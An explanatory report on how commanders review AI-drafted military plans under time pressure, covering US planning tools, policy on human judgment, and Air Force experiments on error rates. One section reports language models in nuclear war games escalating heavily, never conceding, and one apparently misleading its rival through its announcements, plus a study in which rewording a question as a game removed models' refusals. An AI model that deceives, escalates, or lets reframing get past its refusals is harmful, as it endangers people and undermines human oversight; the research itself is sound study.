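# Human approval of machine-generated military plans under time pressure

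## Military plans, the tools that draft them and the people who approve them

A military plan sets out which units will act to reach a stated aim, where and when, with what weapons and supplies, and under whose command. For about two centuries, a commander's staff officers have written these plans by hand, and the largest take months or years. Computers have helped for decades, mostly with scheduling transport. In the 2020s, software began to draft the plans themselves. Programs that United States forces are testing or using can now produce an outline in seconds or minutes, and a person must then decide whether to adopt it.

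Software has made military plans faster to write but not faster to judge. An officer who receives a finished outline still has to identify its assumptions and check whether the fuel will last and whether the plan serves the government's aim. How well anyone can do this in a hurry depends on what a plan is, who approves each part, and how the software produces a proposal.

### What a plan contains

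US forces and most NATO armies write their orders in five paragraphs. The *situation* paragraph describes the enemy, the friendly forces and the ground. The *mission* paragraph states in one sentence who must do what, when, where and why. *Execution*, usually the longest, assigns tasks to units and puts them in sequence. *Sustainment* covers fuel, ammunition, food, medical care and transport, and *command and signal* covers who is in charge and how the headquarters communicate. Annexes contain the detail. In a big plan that involves several services, they run to hundreds of pages and include a dated list of the units and cargo that have to move.

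A full plan starts as a course of action, which outlines one way to carry out the mission. Suppose a brigade must hold a river crossing by dawn on Thursday. In one course of action, the brigade builds a bridge at the northern ford under cover of artillery. In another, it lands infantry on the far bank by helicopter and brings the armour over later. Either fits on a page with a sketch map. Most planning tools (software that drafts, compares or revises courses of action) work at this level, though some also draft full plans and orders.

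Every plan also depends on planning assumptions, which are statements accepted as true without proof because planning cannot continue without them. The brigade's planners might assume that the bridging company will arrive by noon on Wednesday. If it doesn't, the northern crossing will fail, even if the rest of the plan is well written.

### From mission to order

The US Army teaches a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. Joint commands, which direct several services, follow nearly the same steps.

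| Step | What happens | Whose work it is |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | An order or a warning arrives from the headquarters above | The staff gathers documents; the commander gives first guidance and divides the time |
| Mission analysis | Tasks, limits, available forces, facts and assumptions go into a mission statement | The staff drafts; the commander approves the statement and sets out the intent |
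| Course-of-action development | Outline solutions take shape, often two or three | The staff, within the commander's guidance |
| Course-of-action analysis (war-gaming) | Officers play each outline against likely enemy reactions, move by move | The staff |
| Course-of-action comparison | The outlines compete on criteria fixed beforehand | The staff, which then recommends one |
| Course-of-action approval | One outline wins, with or without changes, or all of them go back | The commander |
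| Orders production | The chosen outline becomes a full order with annexes | The staff writes; the commander signs |

A commander short of time can shorten this process, for instance by telling the staff to develop only one course of action. Planning tools are meant to shorten the long middle part, which the staff carries out. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that much of this staff work should be eliminated, because collecting data and assembling briefings take up hours without drawing on anyone's judgment. It also reports that the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide, because their staffs present raw data instead of conclusions.

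The slow middle stages of planning also teach officers where a plan is weak. Officers who have spent a day war-gaming a river crossing know which assumption nearly made it fail, and they would not learn this from a ready-made outline of the same plan. The War on the Rocks essay acknowledges this, describing the review of a polished recommendation at machine speed as a fundamentally different mental task from building one. It therefore proposes cutting the staff who produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it.

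### Three acts that share one name

When someone reports that a plan "has approval", the phrase can refer to any of three acts by different people.

The staff check is the staff's finding that a plan is sound and that the force can carry it out. Intelligence, operations and logistics officers each examine their own part, a military lawyer reviews the legal issues, and the chief of staff combines the findings. A plan is viable if the available forces, weapons, fuel and time allow it, but it may still serve the wrong aim. For major US plans, the Joint Staff in the Pentagon, the services and the supporting commands then do a second round of checks on what the regional headquarters wrote.

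Command approval is the commander's decision to adopt the plan and accept its risks. For a US campaign, the combatant commander makes that decision. This is the four-star officer who heads a regional command such as European Command or a functional one such as Transportation Command. For the river crossing, the colonel who leads the brigade decides. Staff officers make recommendations, but the commander remains responsible.

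Political authorisation is a civilian leader's permission to use force, or to use it in a given way. In the United States it comes from the president and the defence secretary (the Secretary of War, in the present administration's usage). The chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the combatant commander; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises and passes on orders but commands no forces. The secretary also reviews important contingency plans in peacetime. Reviewed plans are kept for possible use, and carrying one out requires a separate order, though the two steps are sometimes confused.

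Britain divides the work in a similar way. Staff at the Permanent Joint Headquarters in Northwood, outside London, write and check the plans for most overseas operations, and the Chief of Joint Operations, who leads that headquarters, takes the command decision. The prime minister, normally with the cabinet, authorises the use of force under the royal prerogative. No statute requires the government to win a vote in Parliament first. Governments have held such votes several times since 2003, but Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without one.

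In a campaign already under way, political authorisation mostly comes before the plans. Ministers or the president set a mandate and rules of engagement, and hundreds of smaller plans then go forward under them. No politician will look at the brigade's crossing. A machine-made plan at that level gets at most a staff check and a commander's approval, and the staff check is the easier of the two to skip. In product demonstrations by Palantir, a US defence software company, an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit and receives options such as an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, which can go to a commander for approval. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes this sequence and mentions no staff check between the analyst's screen and the commander's decision. Demonstrations leave things out, but this is the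 workflow the vendor chose to show.

### How planning tools work

The oldest kind searches for the best plan within limits that someone has written down. Suppose ten transport aircraft must each take one of four routes. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible allocations, far too many for a person to go through. An analyst writes the problem in this form:

choose x to minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i

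Here x is an allocation of aircraft to routes, and f(x) is the number of hours until the last load lands. gᵢ(x) is how much of resource i the allocation uses (fuel at one airfield, parking space at another), and bᵢ is how much is available. The program rejects allocations that exceed a limit and looks for the fastest of the rest. For problems of moderate size, it can also prove that no faster one exists.

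The proof covers only the problem as written. If the figures are right, every plan respects every limit on the list, but a limit that nobody entered has no effect. If the analyst forgot that one runway closes at dusk, the "best" plan may well land half the aircraft there at night. The reviewer therefore has good reason to read the list of limits and little reason to redo the calculation.

Language models work differently. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user then supplies the order from higher command, a list of forces, map data and passages of doctrine, and the model generates a course of action in ordinary military prose. It can use information that nobody has expressed as an equation, such as the wording of a commander's intent. But generating text does not include adding up the fuel. Unless the designers have connected the model to a calculator,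 a database or a simulation, a sentence about a refuelling stop can be wrong and still read as well as a correct one.

Much depends on the documents given to the software. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a trial that the command held in November 2025 with more than 70 leaders. Teams gathered doctrine, manuals and reference papers to give the software accurate material, then used three AI tools to help develop the command's 2026 campaign order. Staff verified the output, and an analyst at the command described the method as "AI generated, human curated". Each team changed tools on the second day, which let people compare how different ways of prompting affected the result.

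The newest planning tools are groups of software agents. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps and can operate other software, for example to query a database or run a simulation. Designers give each agent a part of the job. One might collect reports on the river's depth, another draft crossings, a third run each draft through a simulation and a fourth list the objections. Tadross and Jonker (2026) present this design in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a paper for Scale AI, which sells such systems to the Pentagon. They promise agents that test assumptions in thousands of physics-based simulations overnight. A simulation can catch the fuel error that a language model alone would miss, but the simulation also has to be checked, because a wrong river depth from the first agent passes into every later step, and several agents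 that share the mistake will seem to agree.

### What US forces were using in 2026

Announcements about these systems use "deployed" and "launched" loosely, so it helps to ask whether a headquarters relies on each system for real work and who vouches for the results.

Thunderforge is a prototype that has reached operational headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the system joins Scale AI's agent software to the Lattice platform of the arms maker Anduril and to language-model technology from Microsoft. The military wanted software that would digest large volumes of information, draft plans and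 orders, war-game courses of action automatically and compare their risks. In October 2026 Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an item from the trade publication Breaking Defense, described the technology as deployed at both commands. (The first of them is Pacific Command again, after a change of name this year that a guest mentioned on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*.)

The 36% time saving associated with Thunderforge deserves suspicion. Scale AI advertises it as a cut in "strategic and operational planning time" in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. In the Newsroom America summary, the figure applies only to mission analysis, one of the seven planning steps, and is attributed to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". According to the summary, which also promotes a Scale AI e-book, the testers judged the quality equal to or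 better than that of control groups. Until the testing organisation publishes its method, the 36% remains a vendor's claim about a single step. Tadross and Jonker also describe some of Thunderforge in the future tense, writing that its agents "will be designed" to run the overnight simulations.

The Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT as an experimental testbed, working with the Army's command-and-control developers for more than four years. It took the system to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise held at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory says the system could cut planning time "from days or hours to seconds". The article was published on 24 July, during the exercise, and gives no measurements. The programme's manager,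 Amar Marathe, singles out the problem of getting a commander's intent across to the machine, which is more interesting than the speed. The researchers address this by letting leaders draw on a shared map instead of typing instructions. They also intend to study which skills planners will need once software does the drafting. Like COA-GPT, the Air Force's planning experiments of 2025 were trials.

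The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to War on the Rocks, the system continuously scans intelligence and operational data and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) includes targets among those options, which suggests that the software proposes targets and a person chooses from them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department said at the time that it "would field" such tools, so the launch does not show that they are in general use. The claim that the system produces options within seconds comes from the Pentagon itself.

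By contrast, Transportation Command and Strategic Command already use AI in planning, according to their commanders. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI*, General Randall Reed of Transportation Command says his staff uses it for routing and can give Strategic Command more options earlier. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command and its nuclear forces, says that for nuclear capabilities "we will maintain a human-in-the-loop for decision-making". Both men are users of AI rather than sellers, which gives their accounts some weight, but they name no product and give no figures.

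The most widely used system is probably Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and recommends targets and weapons. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites a Washington Post description of Maven, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, as being in daily use across most parts of the military by March 2026. It is unclear whether Claude will remain in Maven, because the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk after a dispute over permitted uses, and the company has gone to court. The Pentagon has other suppliers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on its classified networks.

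### US policy on human judgment

The central text is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last reissued publicly in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department said when it released the text that people who authorise or operate such weapons must also act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

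Officials left the meaning of "appropriate" open on purpose. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the right level of human judgment depends on factors such as the weapon's function, its surroundings, the ways it might fail and the time available. A commander who has only four minutes can therefore argue that four minutes of judgment was appropriate.

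A larger gap is that the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a plain reading includes software that drafts a course of action. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that propose courses of action would fall. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would close part of the gap by treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, but would still leave out a tool that only plans a river crossing.

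On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon, among other things, what protections the new version would contain for the use of targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Public reporting through October shows no reissued directive. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force, because the Pentagon does not always publish such changes. In April, for example, it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters who saw the document found that it refers to future "systems where AI initiates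 actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing current practice, but the doctrine anticipates a smaller role for humans in future systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill also addresses the use of AI to plan military attacks without such judgment, but that its drafters do not spell out what that judgment would look like.

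On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. It surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon group that helps to teach the tenets has had authority since 2023 to hire ten people, and by February it had filled three of the posts.

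## How often machine-made plans are wrong, and in what way

Most of the public evidence on errors in machine-made plans comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. For each experiment, several software companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks writing tools for one small part of planning. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then work through simulated battles with and without the software.

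### The experiments of 2025

DASH-1 covered the early planning step of listing what a force could do about a given unit or object, such as strike, rescue or resupply it. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the tools cut average decision time to a seventh and produced three times as many valid answers. The officer in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error", but the account includes no error rate for either. The battle managers worked without the tools first and then used them on a similar scenario, so practice may explain part of the gain.

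In July 2025, DASH-2 turned to choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. This is a much smaller task than planning a river crossing, although officers called the results courses of action. A reporter watched part of the event for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In 45-minute simulations, the tools gave battle managers ranked lists of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking. One manager said the same process took about ten minutes without help.

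Two accounts of DASH-2, published within days of each other, give quite different impressions of the machine's plans. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude (no connection with Anthropic's language model), who sat on the team behind the experiment. He says that people made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools made ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but he said their plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

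Both accounts can be true. The official one compares the tools with people, while General Claude compares them with what a plan has to achieve. If people and software each get a quarter of their plans wrong, they are equally accurate, but a quarter of the software's plans are still useless. The only success rate the Air Force gave for DASH-2 was for one unnamed vendor, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. A single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

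The general described the mistakes as subtle. His example, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Such weapons home in on heat, which clouds can hide, but the plan would look sensible to anyone who didn't consider the weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left the programmers no time to build in every factor, and he expected later versions to do better.

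In DASH-3, held in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action for tactical problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

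The trained military crews failed more than half the time. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs the experiments, attributed much of the gap between the crews and the software to the test conditions. He had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, allowed them one hour and kept them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Because the site was unclassified, everyone worked with approximations of the networks and data they knew. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons tables, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company with the 97% score had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its program could read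 them, work that somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

The 97% is also the best score among six commercial tools, and the Air Force gave neither the other scores nor the number of plans judged. The best of several scores tends to overstate a tool's quality, because luck helps decide which tool comes first. Suppose all six tools were equally good, with 90% of their plans viable in the long run, and the judges marked 33 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would score 97% or more by luck would be 61%. The number 33 is invented, but without the real one, nobody outside the Air Force can rule out luck.

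DASH-3 also doesn't show that the software could now handle weather. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes an officer from the unit that hosts the experiments, who calls weather a key focus of DASH-3, but Ohlund says in the official account that it "wasn't a primary focus". The crews had to deal with weather themselves, and we can't tell from the 97% figure whether the tools would still send heat-seeking weapons into cloud.

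Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. But Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the crews would love to have the tools "tomorrow".

### Chained tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One program recommended what to do about a target, another chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces and their timing. Different companies wrote the programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), a captain says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour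 for one tasking and could do five or six in the same time with the tools. Henley gives no error rate. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says analysis of the data is "ongoing".

The error rate matters more in MASH than in the earlier experiments, because mistakes add up along a chain of programs. If three programs are each right 97% of the time, and none catches an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right 0.97³ of the time, or 91%. If each program is right 90% of the time, the chain is right 73% of the time.

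In another DASH in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. The research laboratory measured each run as it happened, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no figures for accuracy or viability. The most recent public figures are therefore still the year-old ones from DASH-3.

### From an error rate to a pile of plans

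A reviewer of ten machine-made plans needs to know how likely it is that at least one is not viable. If each plan is viable with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans is not viable is 1 − pⁿ.

| Share of plans that are viable | Chance of at least one bad plan in ten | Bad plans expected in ten | Bad plans expected in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 26% | 0.3 | 180 |
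| 90% | 65% | 1 | 600 |
| 70% | 97% | 3 | 1,800 |

A commander adopts only one of the ten plans. If the choice were random, the risk of adopting a bad plan from the 97% tool would be 3%. But commanders and software both choose the plan that looks best, and a mistake can make a plan look better. A plan that leaves out a refuelling stop will look faster than nine that include it. If faulty plans always ranked first, the risk would be 26%. The true figure is probably between the two, but the experiments don't show where.

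Assuming that the plans fail independently is also generous, because ten plans from a tool that has no data on cloud will tend to share the same fault. In the extreme case, either all ten are good or all ten are bad. The chance of meeting a bad plan then drops to 3%, but when it happens, comparing the plans gives no warning. Asking the same tool for more options guards against random errors but not against a gap in its data.

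The number of plans can also make a full review impractical. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour. At one minute each, a person would need 100 hours to read 6,000 solutions. The tools ranked their output, and reading only the top solution to each problem would take about 20 minutes. But the ranking comes from the same software and data as the plans, so a reviewer who relies on it has accepted part of the software's assessment before reading any of them.

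### What language models leave out

The Air Force's judges assessed whether a plan would work. Other tests look for what a document leaves out, and the best example is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026). *MA-Bench* tested 20 language models, most of them current, on mission analysis, the step before any course of action. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge.

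Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Military planners had listed 1,257 points across ten such crises, covering what a good brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. Another language model marked the briefs against this list. The best model got 62% of the points right. The models included an answer 58% of the time when a single document stated it outright, 49% when they had to combine facts from several places, and 33% when no document stated it and they had to infer it. Letting a model reason for longer changed its score by at most 0.08 out of 1, and sometimes lowered it.

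About 60% of the failures on required points were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, which a brief called "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but an officer who has to arrange overflight rights needs the names. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them serious. A typical one was presenting an unconfirmed report as fact.

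These scores can't be compared with human performance, because nobody asked a planning staff to write briefs. The length limit cut many briefs short, and the four planners who checked a sample of the marking agreed with one another only moderately. The models also worked from a single prompt, without the databases and simulations that a full planning system would add. A company that sells such systems has some interest in showing that a model alone isn't enough. Still, omissions outnumbered false statements by enough to matter to a reviewer, since even a careful reading of a brief will not reveal what it leaves out.

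### Six kinds of error

A check that exposes one kind of error may be useless for finding another. The table sorts errors roughly from easiest to hardest to find, using the brigade's river crossing as the example.

| Error | Example | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The plan gives the depth of the ford as one metre, and the survey gives two | Someone compares the plan with its source |
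| Ignored constraint | Tanks cross a bridge that can carry only trucks | Someone knows the limit and asks about it |
| Stale data | The bridging company has lost half its vehicles since Monday's report | The figure matches its source, so only the date gives it away |
| Hidden assumption | The timetable works only if the far bank is dry | Someone asks what must be true for the plan to succeed |
| Enemy deception | False radio traffic suggests that the enemy has left the northern ford | Independent evidence contradicts the reports, or someone asks what the enemy wants the brigade to believe |
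| Wrong aim | The brigade takes the crossing by destroying a town that the government wants to protect | Someone compares the plan with its political purpose |

Ohlund's team saw no invented details in DASH-3, where the tools worked from a fixed set of data that people had prepared. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included reports marked as unconfirmed, which left more room for error. In the part of the brief that sets out known facts, the models made the mistakes on the planners' list 44% of the time.

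The choice of infrared weapons in DASH-2 ignored a constraint, as do many supply errors, such as planning a convoy without enough fuel. Errors from stale data are harder to document, but a captain who took part in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. A program that misses a message will keep planning with old information, and its output will not look out of date.

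The models in the Scale AI tests were weak at identifying hidden assumptions. They included only 31% of the required points about what the commander still needed to find out, and 38% of those about future decision points, when the commander must continue, change or stop the plan. A brief with these gaps seems more certain than it should, which may encourage automation bias, the habit of following automated advice even when it is wrong.

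### Deception and wrong aims in simulated crises

Deception and wrong aims are difficult to study in experiments like DASH, where the organisers set the aim and nobody falsifies the data, but simulated crises offer some evidence. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

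In one game, a misleading record led to a wrong forecast. For 18 turns GPT-5.2 tended to announce more than it did, and Gemini treated this as a settled habit. On turn 19, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, reasoning that its own nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2 from going further. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead, and the accident rule then turned it into total war. Payne believes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. Whether or not GPT-5.2 planned this, Gemini drew the wrong conclusion from good data, and a human enemy would work hard to cause the same mistake.

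The evidence on aims is more worrying. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war only once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. A political leader who asked such a model for ten options might receive ten viable plans, none of which offered the other side a concession.

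One model was much more aggressive under deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne warns that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the story. If the deadlines did make the model more aggressive, time pressure may change what a machine proposes as well as how well people check it.

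These results don't prove that a planning tool in a headquarters would recommend nuclear weapons. The games had winners and losers, a staff tool works under orders that limit its choices, and newer models have replaced the ones that Payne tested. Framing also affects whether a model will answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a study from August 2026, several of the nine models refused when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Games may therefore exaggerate what a model would propose in answer to a plain request, but refusals are a weak safeguard if rewording the question can remove them.

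Earlier studies had similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they matter today mainly because later tests, with better models and longer games, still found the problem.

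Wrong aims also arise in ordinary staff work that involves no nuclear decision. In one of the invented crises in the Scale AI tests, American forces are protecting civilians in Cuba, and the president also wants plans for overthrowing the government there, to be used only if he later decides to. The planners' list requires a brief to keep the two missions separate. A course of action that merged them could have enough fuel, the right weapons and a workable timetable, and still start a war the president had not chosen.

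## How long to review: testing the deadline and dividing the time

Finding any of these errors takes time, and the people who approve plans usually work to a deadline. In an invented example, an army brigade with 900 vehicles receives an order at 12:00 to reach a port 400 km away and cover an evacuation there. It must start moving at 18:00. Brigade headquarters may use only two of those six hours, because the brigade's battalions (units of several hundred soldiers) need the other four to load, refuel and brief their crews. A planning tool can draft a course of action for the march in under a minute, so the colonel in command could approve a plan by 12:05 or keep reviewing it until 14:00.

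How long the review should last depends on how likely the plan is to contain a serious mistake, how quickly the staff can find it and how much harm each minute of delay does. The staff should assess the harm from delay first, because a deadline that looks fixed may have hours of slack.

### Testing the deadline

Some deadlines are set by tides, daylight, fuel or the enemy's movements, but others come from a meeting schedule or a habit of answering quickly, and a senior officer can move those with a phone call. The colonel's staff should find out who chose 18:00, and why. If division headquarters, one level up, worked back from the hour when the first ship docks and added three hours for breakdowns, the brigade can ask to use one of those hours for review, leaving two for breakdowns. If the deadline depends on the only good bridge closing at midnight, the brigade may not be able to get more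 time.

Army doctrine, as quoted in *Making Good Decisions on Time* (From the Green Notebook, 2022), defines tempo as speed and rhythm "with respect to the enemy". Deciding in ten minutes instead of an hour gains nothing if the enemy can't act before tomorrow. Fast software makes this easy to forget. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that a capable tool may lead commanders to underestimate how much time and how many people a judgment still needs. A headquarters that sets a short deadline only because its software is fast can drop that deadline.

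The staff should next establish what the brigade would lose by deciding an hour later. The loss rarely grows steadily. A delay may do no harm while the battalions still have time to refuel, but after that every minute adds to the loss. The staff should also ask what it would gain by waiting. If scouts will report on the main bridge at 13:30, a decision at 13:00 means choosing a route without knowing whether the bridge is standing. If no new information is due and nobody has anything left to check, waiting has little value. Political leaders can sometimes find far more time than a brigade can, as President Kennedy did when he took days to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

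Finally, only part of the plan may need an answer now. The colonel can settle different parts at different times, though a planning tool makes it natural to approve everything at once by delivering the routes, halts, fuel stops and positions at the port in one document. The battalions need a warning at noon and their routes by 14:00. Nobody needs to know which battalion will guard which gate of the port until the column is well on its way, and by then the people at the port will be able to describe the gates.

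### Four possible answers

Approving the whole plan at once makes sense when delay would do serious harm and mistakes are easy to correct during execution. The case is stronger if the tool has a good record on the same kind of task in similar conditions. The battalions also get one clear order, which matters because tired people who receive an order in four instalments will mix up the versions. The drawback is that every error the reviewers miss becomes part of the order.

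The colonel can instead approve only those first steps that the brigade could still reverse. Scouts and a small advance party could leave straight away, and at 18:00 the leading battalion could set off along the stretch of road that all the candidate routes share. This keeps the departure time and leaves hours to check the rest of the plan. But the steps stop being reversible as the march goes on, because the vehicles burn fuel, the drivers get tired, and a long column can't easily turn round on a narrow road. The colonel should therefore specify in the approval the last point at which the brigade can still change its mind, such as the junction where the routes divide, and make it a decision point so that the column doesn't carry on by default.

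A smaller step is to prepare without committing. The crews load, refuel and study the maps for each candidate route, but the column stays where it is. If the plan turns out to be bad, no one has to be recalled, and the brigade can leave soon after the colonel decides. Some of the work may be wasted, and soldiers who spend the afternoon loading for the wrong task will start the march tired. An enemy can also see the preparations and may mistake them for the start of the move.

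Refusal is right when the plan breaks a limit that nobody can lift, or when it serves the wrong aim. It may also be right when the reviewers can't tell whether the plan works. Refusing a plan doesn't cancel the mission, so the colonel needs a replacement, such as a standard march that the brigade has rehearsed. A refusal at 12:50 leaves time for another draft, but one at 13:55 leaves almost none. Planning tools can produce a second draft with little effort, but someone still has to review it, and a staff that rejects three drafts in a row will have used most of its two hours.

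It seems best for this brigade to prepare from noon, approve the routes by 14:00 and leave the positions at the port until later. The brigade can choose this timing without knowing whether the machine's plan is good, so the timing is a reasonable place to start.

### Army rules for short planning time

The two-hour limit in the example comes from a rule of thumb that the US Army teaches its leaders. A headquarters should use at most a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates, who also have to plan. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, a paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Perez (2025) writes that having only a few hours is no excuse for breaking the rule.

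The rule applies again at each level below. If the battalions receive the order at 14:00 and take a third of their four hours, they use 80 minutes and leave 160. The companies then use about 53 minutes, which leaves the platoons, who check the tyres, roughly 107 minutes before departure. An extra hour of review at brigade headquarters cuts the platoons' time to 80 minutes if the battalions and companies shorten their own planning in proportion. If they take as long as they had intended, the platoons lose the full hour.

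Perez works through the rule for a mechanised infantry company that must move in three hours. The captain, who has one hour, spends five minutes confirming the order, warning the platoons and starting any movement needed regardless of the plan. A tentative plan and reconnaissance take 25 minutes, completing the plan takes 20 and issuing the order takes ten. The warning names the likely formation, so the crews can start rehearsing while the captain is still planning. The platoons report their supplies within 20 minutes. Before issuing the order, the captain asks the company's leaders for an update, in case they have failed to report something that would stop the plan from working. This check takes little time, and the leaders have just been looking at the vehicles.

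The method works because the company has practised it. Its written procedures already describe two standard formations for the task and the rehearsals for them, so a few sentences over the radio are enough. Perez presents the method as a last resort that shouldn't replace detailed planning when there is time for it. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that observers at the Army's training centres consistently find that larger staffs also do better in exercises when they have trained on the full procedure beforehand. Even with a fast tool, an untrained staff is likely to spend its two hours working out who should check what.

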